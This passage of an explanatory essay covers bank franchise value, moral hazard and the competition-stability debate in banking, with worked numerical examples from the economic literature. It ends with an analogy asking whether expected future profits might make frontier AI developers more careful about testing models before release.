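# Bank franchise value and risk-taking as an analogy for restraint by AI developers

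## Why a bank's future profits might affect the risks it takes

Franchise value is the present value of the future profits that a firm loses if it has to close. The term is used mostly in banking economics, where many papers call it charter value. Since the 1980s, economists have disagreed about how it affects bank lending. Some argue that a bank with large future profits lends carefully because it would lose them if it failed, so fierce competition makes banks more reckless by reducing those profits. Others argue that competition makes banks safer, for instance because borrowers are less likely to default on cheaper loans. The evidence is mixed. The question also matters for companies that build advanced AI, since they too may have large future profits and may do a great deal of damage while pursuing them.

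### Who pays when a loan goes bad

A bank takes in deposits, many of which customers can withdraw at short notice, and lends the money out for much longer. Marques (2025), in *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking*, a background paper for the OECD, traces much of the fragility of banks to this arrangement, because savers may all want their money at once and a bank knows less about its borrowers than they know about themselves. The bank's owners supply a small part of the funds, called capital, which takes the first losses. If a loan of 100 brings back only 98, the owners lose 2 and the depositors lose nothing.

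Under limited liability, however, a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Once losses have used up a bank's capital, any further losses fall on someone else. Without deposit insurance, that would be the depositors. In the United States, federal insurers have covered deposits since 1934, up to a limit per account, and taxpayers back the insurers.

Suppose a bank lends 100 for a year, using 95 from depositors and 5 from its owners, and pays no interest on deposits. It has two possible borrowers. One is sure to repay 102. The other has a venture with an even chance of success, and will repay 120 if it succeeds and 70 if it fails.

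| | Safe loan | Risky loan, venture works | Risky loan, venture fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | 102 | 120 | 70 |
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners keep | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The risky borrower repays 95 on average, less than the bank lent, so this is a bad loan. The owners should still prefer it to the safe loan, because it brings them 12.5 on average instead of 7. They keep everything above 95 when the venture works, and when it fails they bear only 5 of the 30 lost, while the insurer bears the other 25. If the owners had to cover that 25 themselves, the risky loan would bring them nothing on average and they would choose the safe one.

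Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Deposit insurance makes it worse because insured depositors have little reason to care about the risky loan, while uninsured depositors who hear about it may ask for a higher interest rate or take their money elsewhere. The insurance premium did not discourage risk in the American system's first decades either. According to Econlib's *Deposit Insurance*, banks paid a flat rate on their deposits, regardless of how much risk they took.

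*Banking system stability* (2025), a cross-country analysis of cybercrime laws and banks, points out that heavy borrowing and limited liability also push banks towards risk, whether or not a government insures their deposits. This matters for comparisons with other industries, because most of them have nothing like deposit insurance.

### What a bank loses by failing

The example so far covers only one year. A bank that survives the year can lend again, and if it earns more than it needs to stay in business, its owners stand to lose that future surplus as well as their capital. This surplus is called rent. The safe loan earns 2 a year. If the owners could earn 10 percent on their money elsewhere, they need 0.5 of the 2 to make it worth keeping their 5 of capital in the bank, and the remaining 1.5 is rent.

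Franchise value adds up all the future rents, counting later ones for less. For a rent π that arrives every year for ever, beginning a year from now, and a yearly discount rate r, the sum is

V = π/(1 + r) + π/(1 + r)² + π/(1 + r)³ + … = π/r.

Discounted at 10 percent, a rent of 1.5 a year gives a franchise value of 15. The safe loan leaves the owners with 7 plus the franchise, or 22 in all. The risky loan leaves them with 12.5 on average, plus 7.5 for an even chance of keeping the franchise, or 20 in all. The owners now choose the safe loan, and with these two borrowers they will do so whenever the franchise is worth more than 11.

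If rival lenders force the safe loan's repayment down to 101 while the risky loan stays the same, the rent drops to 0.5 a year and the franchise value to 5. The risky loan is then worth 15 to the owners and the safe loan is worth 11, so they choose the risky loan. Their choice also depends on how long the profits last. If the bank still earned a rent of 1.5 a year but expected it to end after five years, the franchise would be worth only about 5.7, too little to keep the owners from gambling.

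*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and little or no franchise value and lends to a high-tech start-up. If the start-up fails, the bank's owners lose very little. If it grows into the leader of its industry, the bank gains a valuable long-term customer, and its owners are likely to avoid further risky lending and put in more capital to protect what they have gained. In this account, the same owners become more cautious because the bank's prospects have improved.

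This argument assumes that the owners lose the franchise when a bank fails, even if the business survives. The US insurer usually looks for another bank to take over a failed bank's loans and deposits. Some of the customer relationships survive the move, but the old owners no longer profit from them. If a rescue lets the owners keep a share, they have less to lose from failure. Thomson's *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* describes the case of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank that the government bailed out in 1984. Its original shareholders received rights to buy shares in the reorganised bank, worth about $155 million the day after the announcement, or close to a fifth of the new bank's estimated equity. The effect of franchise value on risk-taking therefore depends heavily on the closure rule, which determines when a failing firm loses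 its right to operate.

### Where franchise value comes from

Some of a bank's rents come from rules that keep rivals out. If the authorities grant few new banking licences, existing banks can charge more for loans and pay less for deposits. Limits on branching have the same effect within a town or state because they stop outside banks from opening offices there. A ceiling on deposit interest rates prevents banks from bidding against each other for savers' money. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, by Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, presents a model in which such ceilings encourage prudent investment because they raise franchise value. All these rules create market power, the ability to keep prices above cost because rivals are few, weak or kept out.

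A well-run bank can also earn rents of its own. Over years of lending to a firm, it learns things about the firm's finances that no other lender knows, which makes the next loan cheaper to arrange. Depositors who like a bank's branches and services accept less interest than they could get elsewhere. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (Simon Kwan and Zinnia Martinez, 2024) cites an estimate that cheap deposits were worth about $1.7 trillion to American banks in 2023, roughly as much as the banks had lost on paper when rising interest rates cut the value of their loans and securities. But the franchise is worth nothing once a bank fails. Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits during the pandemic, put much of the money into long-term bonds, and collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

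Thomson counts underpriced deposit insurance among the sources of a savings institution's franchise value, and it does add to what the owners would lose if the institution closed. But a government guarantee like this is worth most to a bank that takes large risks, as the insurer's 25 in the example shows. Its value can therefore grow as owners become less careful, unlike rents from loyal customers, which give owners a reason to be careful.

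Nobody can observe franchise value directly. *Failing Banks* (2025), a study of why banks fail, uses a range of plausible values and notes that franchise value shifts with technology, regulation and competition. The usual stand-in is Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them. Demsetz and colleagues estimate the market value by adding the stock-market value of a bank's shares to the book value of its debts. They estimate the replacement cost as the book value of the bank's assets minus goodwill (the premium a firm has paid over book value when buying other businesses). If the market values a bank's assets at $520 million and replacing them would cost $500 million, the franchise is worth $20 million and q is 1.04. If replacing the assets would cost $1 billion, the same $20 million franchise gives a q of 1.02.

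The ratio is calculated from a share price, so it can't be used for banks whose shares do not trade. It also depends on accounts that record many assets at what the bank once paid for them, and Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, warn that past luck with loans and investments can distort it. The guarantee problem is harder to fix. About a month before regulators closed Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in 1985, its shares had a market value of $19.21 million, although its recorded debts exceeded its assets by $58.091 million. Thomson reads the share price as the value of being allowed to stay open while insolvent. A franchise value calculated from that price would have been large, but it would not have measured the value of the bank's customers.

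### Protected profits and the savings and loan crisis

For much of the twentieth century, American law sheltered banks from competition. A 1956 federal amendment effectively stopped bank holding companies from operating across state lines, and before 1970 about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders. Regulation Q, a Federal Reserve rule, capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. An old joke held that bankers followed a 3-6-3 rule: borrow at 3 percent, lend at 6 percent and be on the golf course by 3 o'clock. In *The 3-6-3 Rule*, Walter (2006) finds considerable evidence that the regulations dampened competition, but suspects that the joke exaggerates their effect.

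Banks lost their protection from competition over about twenty years. Money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt, began to offer close substitutes for deposits in the late 1970s. Cash machines let banks reach new towns without building full branches. Between 1975 and 1992, two-thirds of the states loosened their branching rules, and Regulation Q's ceilings on deposit interest rates were gone by the mid-1980s. By mid-1990, by Furlong and Kwan's figures, more than half of the publicly traded bank holding companies had a market value below the book value of their equity, which implies a negative franchise value. The companies recovered strongly in the following years.

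The worst trouble came at savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates. When interest rates shot up at the end of the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages earned the same. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, the industry's tangible capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. At the end of 1982, about 415 thrifts were insolvent. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but the thrifts' own insurance fund held $6.3 billion.

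So the authorities let the thrifts stay open and tried to help them grow out of trouble. Regulators cut the capital requirement, the minimum amount of funding a thrift must have from its owners, from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 removed the ceilings on deposit rates and let thrifts make much riskier loans. The 1980 law also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, which made it easy for even an insolvent thrift to attract money. A new thrift with $2 million of capital could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year.

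Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* describes how insolvent "zombie" thrifts offered depositors ever higher rates and gambled on riskier and riskier projects. The thrift industry's assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrift assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986 as thrifts put money into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, though the FDIC thinks high-risk loans to property developers caused most of the damage. The FDIC puts the final cost at about $160 billion, including money from private sources. Robinson puts the cost to taxpayers alone at up to $124 billion.

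Demsetz and colleagues see the thrift industry as a large-scale version of FirstRisk Bank. Competition had reduced the thrifts' franchise value, and a new market in mortgage securities had made home lending less profitable, so once their capital was gone, the owners had little reason to rebuild it and a strong incentive to gamble with insured deposits. That fits the arithmetic of the example well, but we can't tell from the crisis how much of the gambling came from lost franchise value, because capital collapsed, insurance grew and supervision weakened in the same few years. The branching reforms also fit poorly with the simple view that protection from competition keeps lending sound. *The Benefits of Branching* (1997) reports that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after states lifted their limits on branching, mainly because better banks expanded at the expense of worse ones.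 In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) set out to test whether lost profits made commercial banks more reckless.

### Asking the same question about AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model or using it inside the company, the developer must decide how long to test it and how well to guard it against theft and misuse. More testing or protection takes money and time. A reckless release has less of either than the developer would choose if it bore all the harm. The developer resembles a bank because its owners profit if an early release goes well, while much of the harm from a bad one could fall on outsiders, and limited liability caps what the owners can lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with frontier AI, makes part of this comparison by citing the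 too-big-to-fail problem in banking as an example of how free government protection can distort the care that firms take. Nobody seems yet to have applied the full banking argument, including the part about franchise value, to AI developers. If the argument does apply to them, a developer that expects large profits for many years might delay a risky model to protect those profits, and one that expects rivals to compete its profits away would have less reason to wait.

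## The view that protected profits make banks careful

American deposit insurers charged banks a flat rate for half a century, so bank owners could always have gained by taking more risk with insured deposits. Yet Keeley points out that serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Demsetz and colleagues count an average of almost 100 bank failures a year in the 1980s, the highest rate in fifty years. One explanation, the competition-fragility view, is that competition lowers franchise value and so leads banks to take more risk.

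### Extreme caution or extreme risk

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, questioned the standard theory of the time, that a bank's owners do best by exploiting flat-rate deposit insurance. The theory left out the bank's charter, its licence to operate, which the owners lose if the bank becomes insolvent. Marcus showed that when the charter is valuable, the owners' best policy can be either extreme caution or extreme risk. As the charter loses value, extreme risk is the best policy in more cases.

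A small example shows why owners may go to extremes. A bank owes its depositors 90, and its owners have put in 10. It can keep the 100 safe or make a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing a fixed sum. If it loses more than 10, it fails, and the owners lose the franchise as well as their 10.

| | No bet | Bet of 12 | Bet of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital afterwards, on average | 10 | 11 | 15 |
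| Total if the franchise is worth 15 | 25 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| Total if the franchise is worth 5 | 15 | 13.5 | 17.5 |

The bet of 12 is the worst choice at either franchise value, because it puts the whole franchise at risk for very little extra profit. The owners will therefore make either no bet or the largest one they can. When the franchise's value falls from 15 to 5, they jump from no bet to the bet of 20. *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Repullo, 2002) describes a similar jump in a 1994 model by Suarez, where a bank goes from the least possible risk to the most once its market power drops below a critical level.

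If real banks behave like this, their profits could shrink for years with no visible effect on their lending, and then a small further loss could change their behaviour completely. Marcus wrote while the US government was making it easier to open banks, which reduced the value of existing charters. He warned that more banks could become insolvent unless the government offset this.

### Keeley's evidence from large banks

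Keeley tested the competition-fragility view on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. He hypothesized that banks bought riskier assets and held less capital as they lost franchise value.

Keeley measured franchise value with the market-to-book version of Tobin's q, which Demsetz and colleagues later adopted. Keeley measured default risk in two ways. One was the interest rate that a bank paid on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits. These exceed the insurance limit, so their buyers demand a higher rate from a bank that looks at risk of failing. The other was the bank's capital as a share of its assets, with the capital valued at market prices.

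Keeley's results supported the hypothesis. He found that franchise value fell from the 1950s through the 1970s, as deregulation and new competitors reduced the banks' protection. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) credits Keeley with linking this decline to a rise in measures of bank risk, and so to a greater danger of losses for the deposit insurer. Banks with less franchise value tended to have thinner capital and to pay more for uninsured money.

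The evidence from capital is weaker than it looks, because a bank's share price enters into both sides of the comparison. If the share price goes up, q and the market-value capital ratio both rise, even if the bank has done nothing about its risks. The rates on large certificates of deposit don't have this problem, but they could still mislead, since news of bad loans would both lower a bank's share price and raise the rate it has to offer. In that case, risk would be reducing franchise value, rather than low franchise value leading to risk. The timing also fits more than one explanation. Franchise value fell over three decades and the wave of failures came at the end of them, which could reflect a sudden jump of the kind in the example or a separate shock in the 1980s, such as the rise in interest rates that ruined the thrifts.

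### Banks with more to lose

Demsetz and colleagues studied the question using data from 1986 to 1994 on more than 100 publicly traded bank holding companies. Their assets in 1993 ranged from $170 million to $231 billion, and together the companies held a little less than half of all American banking assets. Most companies appear in the data for the whole period, which gives 938 yearly observations.

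They measured risk mainly by how much a company's weekly stock returns varied over a year. This measure reflects everything investors can see, including the company's loans, debts, derivatives and capital. The annualised standard deviation averaged 33 percent but ranged from about 10 percent to more than 180 percent. To make it less likely that risk was driving franchise value, they measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk over the year that followed. They also controlled for the company's size, income growth in the states where it operated, and changes that affected all banks in a given year.

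Each additional percentage point of franchise value, relative to a bank's assets, was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk. A bank with a franchise worth 5 percent of its assets would be about 18 percent less risky than a similar bank with no franchise value. Most banks in the sample differed by less than that. The standard deviation of the market-to-book ratio was 3 points, which corresponds to a difference in risk of about 11 percent. The pattern also held when Demsetz and colleagues compared each company only with itself in other years, though the effect was slightly smaller, at 2.9 percent per point. A lasting trait, such as a cautious culture, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

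The banks with more franchise value protected it by holding more capital and by spreading their lending more evenly across property, consumer, business and other loans. They did not lend less or avoid business loans, which are riskier than mortgages. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that banks find it costly to change what they lend, and that a bank with many loans may owe part of its franchise value to its relationships with borrowers. Differences in capital explain only a modest part of the lower risk, since a point of franchise value still went with 2.9 percent less risk among banks with the same capital ratio.

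They had expected that banks might do less to limit risks shared across the industry, because the government is more likely to help when many banks get into trouble at once. But franchise value had much the same effect on shared risks as on risks specific to one bank. Underpriced deposit insurance inflates q and is worth more to riskier banks, so it should also have worked against their finding.

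This is good evidence that banks with valuable prospects are more careful, but weaker evidence that governments can make banks careful by protecting them from competition. By the late 1980s most of the legal barriers were falling, and Demsetz and colleagues thought that efficiency and relationships with borrowers had become more important sources of franchise value. They controlled for market concentration and found that it did not explain the link between franchise value and risk. A well-run bank may be both more profitable and better at managing risk, and shielding a badly run bank from its rivals would raise its profits without improving its management. Furlong and Kwan also find that the effect of franchise value weakened in later years.

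Demsetz and colleagues give one reason to value a franchise above capital as a safeguard. Capital shrinks in a recession, when a bank's owners may be most tempted to gamble. A bank that earns its rents by operating at low cost can expect to keep earning them then, so its owners still have something to protect.

### A model of the decision to gamble

Hellmann and colleagues worked out the argument formally. In their model, a bank begins each year by choosing the interest rate r it will pay on deposits. Savers care only about the rate because their deposits are insured, so a bank that pays more than its rivals attracts more money. The bank then invests in one of two assets. The prudent asset always returns α. The gamble returns γ, which is more than α, with probability θ, and otherwise returns so little that the bank fails. Its average return is less than α.

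A regulator can't see in advance which asset the bank has chosen, but it inspects the bank at the end of the year and always closes it if it can't repay its depositors in full. Owners who gamble and fail therefore lose the franchise, which real closure rules do not guarantee.

Bizzotto (2016), in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simpler version in which the bank has no capital. A prudent bank then earns α − r on each unit of deposits. A gambling bank earns γ − r if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or θ(γ − r) on average. The discount factor δ is the value today of a profit of 1 next year. If the bank stays prudent for ever, its profits are worth

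V = (α − r) + δ(α − r) + δ²(α − r) + … = (α − r)/(1 − δ).

This sum includes the current year's profit. The franchise value is the part that starts next year, δV, and a bank that gambles loses it with probability 1 − θ. The bank therefore stays prudent if

θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (1 − θ)δV.

The left side is the extra profit the bank can expect this year if it gambles, and the right side is the franchise value it can expect to lose.

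In a simple example, a bank can choose between a prudent asset that returns 8 percent and a gamble that returns 12 percent with probability 0.8 and loses 20 percent otherwise. The gamble is the worse investment because it returns only 5.6 percent on average. The figures below are for each 100 of deposits, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Deposit rate | 3% | 6.4% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if prudent | 5 | 1.6 | 1 |
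| Average profit if gambling | 7.2 | 4.48 | 4 |
| Gain from gambling this year | 2.2 | 2.88 | 3 |
| Value of staying prudent, V | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Expected loss of franchise value | 9 | 2.88 | 1.8 |

At a deposit rate of 3 percent, the bank would give up 9 to gain 2.2, so it stays prudent. At 7 percent, it would give up only 1.8 to gain 3, so it gambles. The gain and the loss are equal at 6.4 percent, and above that rate the bank gambles.

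Competition makes this bank reckless almost entirely by reducing the value of its future profits. Each extra point of interest on deposits adds only 0.2 to the gain from gambling, because a bank that fails doesn't have to pay the extra interest. But the same point takes 1.8 off the expected loss, because it reduces the bank's profit in every future year.

Rearranging the condition gives the highest deposit rate at which the bank stays prudent:

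r̂ = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δα.

In the example, this threshold is 16δ − 8 percent. If the owners care less about the future and δ is 0.8, they start to gamble when the deposit rate passes 4.8 percent. If they care only about the current year, they gamble at any deposit rate above −8 percent. As δ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 8 percent, and the owners stay prudent as long as doing so earns them any profit. The argument therefore depends on who makes the decisions, because a manager who expects to leave in two years may discount later profits far more heavily than the owners would.

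### How competition pushes banks past the threshold

In the model, the deposit rate depends on how readily savers move their money. Suppose a bank attracts ε percent more deposits when it raises its rate by 1 percent of its current level, for instance from 5 percent to 5.05 percent. Prudent banks that compete with each other then pay αε/(1 + ε). In the example, they pay 3 percent if ε is 0.6, 6.4 percent if it is 4, and 7 percent if it is 7. But if ε is above 4, the banks can't all stay prudent, because each would do better by gambling. Hellmann and colleagues show that in a sufficiently competitive market without regulation, the only stable outcome in which all banks behave alike is that they hold no capital and gamble.

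Banks stop being prudent a little before the market rate reaches 6.4 percent. At that rate, a prudent bank earns 1.6 on 100 of deposits, while a gambling bank earns 4.48 on average. A bank that intends to gamble wants more deposits than its prudent rivals do, so it offers a slightly higher rate to get them. The insolvent thrifts of the 1980s did much the same with insured deposits. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit how fast banks grow, although this would also hold back banks that grow because they are good at their business.

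Repullo describes another way gambling can sustain itself. When profit margins are moderate, the market can settle with either all banks prudent or all banks gambling. If the other banks gamble, they bid deposit rates up so far that a prudent bank earns too little for prudence to be worthwhile. If the others are prudent, deposit rates stay lower, and each bank expects enough future profit to want to protect it. Two banking systems with the same number of banks and the same investment opportunities could therefore behave very differently.

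### Why more capital may not be enough

The usual remedy is a capital requirement. Hellmann and colleagues agree that owners gamble less when they have more of their own money at stake, but point out that capital is expensive. If the owners could earn more by investing their money elsewhere, requiring them to keep more of it in the bank reduces the bank's profits every year, and therefore its franchise value.

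Suppose the bank in the example pays 7 percent on deposits and must now hold capital equal to 12 percent of its deposits. The capital costs 12 percent a year but earns only 8 percent in the prudent asset.

| For each 100 of deposits | No capital | 12 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if prudent, after the cost of capital | 1 | 0.52 |
| Average profit if gambling, after the cost of capital | 4 | 1.31 |
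| Gain from gambling this year | 3 | 0.79 |
| Value of staying prudent, V | 10 | 5.2 |
| Expected loss of franchise value | 1.8 | 0.94 |

The gain from gambling falls by almost three-quarters, because the owners now lose their 12 if the gamble fails. The franchise value falls by almost half. In this case the requirement makes the bank prudent, but that takes more capital than a regulator would expect from looking at a single year.

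Hellmann and colleagues show that a higher capital requirement can make a bank more likely to gamble, because the damage to franchise value can be the larger of the two effects. This happens when owners are very patient and so value future profits highly. But the example suggests that this outcome needs unusual conditions. With a discount factor of 0.9, extra capital increases gambling only if it costs more than about 18 percent a year, while the owners discount the future at about 11 percent. Repullo objects that owners in that position would reinvest their profits in the bank until they no longer needed expensive outside money. If the cost of capital equals the owners' discount rate, extra capital makes the bank in the example more careful at any rate below 100 percent. For most of their paper, Hellmann and colleagues assume that capital reduces gambling on balance.

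They add that the cost of capital may rise when a regulator raises the capital requirement for every bank at once, since all the banks need more capital from the same investors. The banks may also have more money to lend in total, which pushes down the return on loans. Both changes would reduce franchise value further.

### The case for capping deposit rates

Hellmann and colleagues recommended combining a ceiling on deposit rates with a lower capital requirement. If the market rate in the example is 7 percent, a ceiling of 6.4 percent raises V from 10 to 16 and keeps the bank prudent without any capital. Savers earn 0.6 percentage points less. But a capital requirement also hurts savers, because banks that have to hold expensive capital offer less for deposits. Hellmann and colleagues prove that for any policy that relies on capital alone, there is a combination of a ceiling and a lower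 capital requirement under which savers earn the same rate and banks make more profit.

They do not think keeping new banks out is enough. With fewer banks, each would earn more, but each could still raise its deposit rate to draw money from the others and gamble with it. A ceiling on deposit rates prevents this directly, and may do so even if it is too high to affect prudent banks. If prudent banks pay 6 percent, a ceiling of 6.3 percent changes nothing for them, but it stops a bank that wants to gamble from offering 7 or 8 percent to grow quickly.

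Because Regulation Q stopped American banks from offering better rates, they competed with free toasters, advertising and extra branches, which used up part of the protected profit. After the oil shock of 1973, inflation rose above the ceiling, so savers lost purchasing power by keeping money in the bank and many moved it elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues would avoid this by setting the ceiling at a fixed margin above the yield on government debt, which moves with inflation. The regulator would still have to pick the right margin, because the old problems return if it is too small and the ceiling won't stop banks from gambling if it is too large.

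Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (1999), in *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization*, apply the argument to the years in which a government opens up its banking market. Franchise value depends on expected profits, so it falls as soon as the government announces the change, even if new rivals arrive much later. Suppose the bank in the example now pays 3 percent on deposits but learns that competition will push the rate to 7 percent from next year. Its franchise value drops at once from 45 to about 13, even allowing for what it could earn by gambling later. The expected loss from a gamble today falls from 9 to 2.6, only slightly more than the gain of 2.2. They therefore advise regulators to tighten the rules for a while before relaxing them, for instance by lowering the deposit ceiling. Banks would then earn higher profits during the change, which they could use to build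 up capital.

### Who bears the cost of capital

Repullo accepts that thin profit margins lead banks to gamble but disagrees about capital requirements. In Repullo's model, banks stand at equal distances around a circle, and savers find it costly to travel to a bank. This gives each bank some market power over the savers nearby. If travelling one full circuit costs μ and there are n banks, each bank ends up with a margin of μ/n after paying for its capital. The deposit rate is

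r = α − μ/n − (ρ − α)k,

where ρ is the cost of capital and k is the capital that the bank must hold per unit of deposits. The last term is the extra cost of funding the bank with capital, and it comes entirely out of the savers' interest. The bank's margin stays at μ/n whatever the requirement, so its franchise value doesn't change. Only the owners' larger stake is left to affect their behaviour, and a high enough requirement always makes prudence possible. In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, the threshold r̂ shows how a bank behaves at a given deposit rate, so it leaves out the relief that the bank gets when deposit rates fall.

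In Repullo's numerical example, a prudent investment returns 10 percent, a gamble returns 20 percent with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses everything, and capital costs 20 percent. With no regulation, banks can all stay prudent only if their margin is at least 8.6 percentage points. If the margin is 5 points, Repullo's formulas give three ways to make them prudent.

| Policy | Amount needed | Rate savers receive |
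|---|---|---|
| Same capital requirement for all banks | 21% of deposits | 2.9% |
| Ceiling on deposit rates | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Capital requirement for gambling banks only | 14% of deposits | 5% |

The ceiling is slightly better for savers here than the general capital requirement, in line with what Hellmann and colleagues argue. It is also better for the banks, whose margin rises to 6.7 points. When the gamble is attractive enough, either policy would work only if savers accepted negative interest rates.

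A requirement that applies only to gambling banks avoids this problem. Prudent banks never have to hold the extra capital, so they go on paying savers 5 percent. But a regulator who could easily tell which banks were gambling could forbid the gambling. Repullo answers that a regulator might persuade banks to reveal their risks by letting them use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need, as the international Basel rules were about to allow. He does not show that banks would report those risks honestly.

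Repullo's claim that savers bear the whole cost of capital also depends on the strong assumption that they can put their money only in banks and that the total they deposit never changes. American savers in the late 1970s could move to money market funds, so a bank that tried to pass the whole cost on to them would have lost deposits. To keep them, the bank would have had to pay part of the cost out of its own profits, which would have lowered its franchise value, as Hellmann and colleagues supposed.

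## The views that market power makes banks riskier

In the models of Hellmann and colleagues and of Repullo, banks compete for savers' money and themselves decide how much risk to take with it. Other economists have changed these assumptions and found that market power can make banks riskier. If borrowers choose the risk, a bank that charges them more may push them into riskier projects. A profitable core business may also let a bank borrow more to make a larger gamble, if the bank can choose how much to borrow.

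### When borrowers choose the risk

De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, objected that the view that competition makes banks unstable had made regulators and central bankers wary of competition and led them to encourage mergers when banking became unstable. They thought the theory behind this was fragile. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, presented a model in which banks compete for loans as well as deposits. In this model, a bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and its borrowers respond by choosing riskier projects.

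Suppose a firm borrows 100 from a bank, which owes its depositors 102 for each 100 it lends. The firm can choose between two projects. The safer project returns 125 with probability 0.95, and the riskier one returns 130 with probability 0.75. Both return nothing if they fail. The riskier project is a bad investment because it returns 97.5 on average, less than the 100 invested.

| Loan repayment | 104 | 110 |
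|---|---|---|
| Firm's average profit from the sound project | 19.95 | 14.25 |
| Firm's average profit from the bold project | 19.5 | 15 |
| Project the firm chooses | Sound | Bold |
| Chance that the loan fails | 5% | 25% |
| Bank's average profit | 1.9 | 6 |

Each extra 1 of interest costs the firm 0.95 on average if it chooses the sound project, but only 0.75 if it chooses the bold one, because a firm that fails doesn't pay the interest. Once the repayment rises above 106.25, the firm prefers the bold project. The bank still gains by charging 110, because it keeps the wider margin when the project works and the deposit insurer pays when it doesn't. If competition forces the repayment down to 104, the loan becomes much safer. A higher loan rate can also bankrupt a firm that hasn't changed its plans, because it owes more.

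*Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk* (De Nicolò and Lucchetta 2009) describes this as the franchise value argument applied to firms as well as banks. A firm that pays less for its loan expects more profit, so it has more to lose and takes more care. Competition still raises what the bank pays for deposits and reduces its franchise value. But the bank affects risk only through the rate it charges on loans, and under fairly standard assumptions, banks that face more competition charge lower rates.

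### How lower loan rates can weaken a bank

In the example, a bank fails whenever its borrower does. The bank in Boyd and de Nicoló's model makes many loans, but it also fails when its borrowers do, because they are all alike and their projects succeed or fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, point out that this assumption leaves out the income from loans that are repaid. If loans don't all fail together, a bank can use the interest from firms that repay to cover its losses on firms that don't, and lower loan rates reduce that interest.

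If a bank charges a loan rate R, pays a deposit rate r and loses a fraction γ of what it lends to a firm that fails, the largest share of its loans that can fail before the bank does is

(R − r)/(R + γ).

The table below assumes a deposit rate of 2 percent and a loss of 40 percent on failed loans. The average failure rates are invented, but they rise with the loan rate, as Boyd and de Nicoló predict.

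| Loan rate | 3% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that fail in an average year | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Failures that the bank can survive | 2.3% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Failures it can survive, as a multiple of the average | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

When competition lowers the loan rate from 10 to 6 percent, the bank becomes safer, because fewer defaults more than make up for the lost interest income. When the rate falls further to 3 percent, defaults fall again, but the bank has very little interest income left to cover its losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo generally find this U-shaped relationship, in which more competition first reduces the risk of bank failure and then increases it.

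*Competition and the risk of bank failure* (Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto, 2021) explains that the result depends on whether loans fail together. If they always do, a failing bank has no good loans whose interest could offset its losses, and Boyd and de Nicoló are right. If failures are independent, a bank with many loans can predict its losses and cover them in its rates. For cases in between, Martinez-Miera and Repullo prove that the loss of interest income matters more than safer borrowing once there are enough banks. Their simulations show that safer borrowing can matter more when there are few banks, especially if loans tend to fail together.

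Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto doubt that competition would make banks safer, even in a concentrated market. In their model, each firm has only one possible project, and the safest projects are the least profitable when they succeed. A higher loan rate therefore drives the safest firms away, so a bank's loans become riskier without any firm changing its plans. But the extra interest protects the bank by more than the riskier mix of firms harms it, except at loan rates higher than any that banks would charge in the model. Their proof covers only one distribution of risks. They think Boyd and de Nicoló got the opposite result by assuming identical borrowers.

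### Banks that choose their borrowers

A bank also has some control over the risk of its loans. It can lend to riskier industries, for instance, or check on its borrowers less often. Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, points to a 2010 model by Wagner that allows for this and can reverse Boyd and de Nicoló's result.

In Wagner's model, competition lowers loan rates and each firm chooses a safer project, as Boyd and de Nicoló expect. But this leaves the bank with less risk than it wants, so it looks for a riskier firm to lend to. It also now has less to lose from a bad loan, so it ends up with more risk than it started with.

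Suppose a bank that owes its depositors 102 can lend to an ordinary firm, which repays with probability 0.95, or to a riskier firm, which owes 1 more but repays with probability only 0.85. If the ordinary firm owes 112, the bank earns 9.5 on average from the ordinary firm and 9.35 from the riskier one. If competition cuts the ordinary firm's repayment to 104, the bank earns 1.9 from the ordinary firm and 2.55 from the riskier one, so it switches to the riskier firm.

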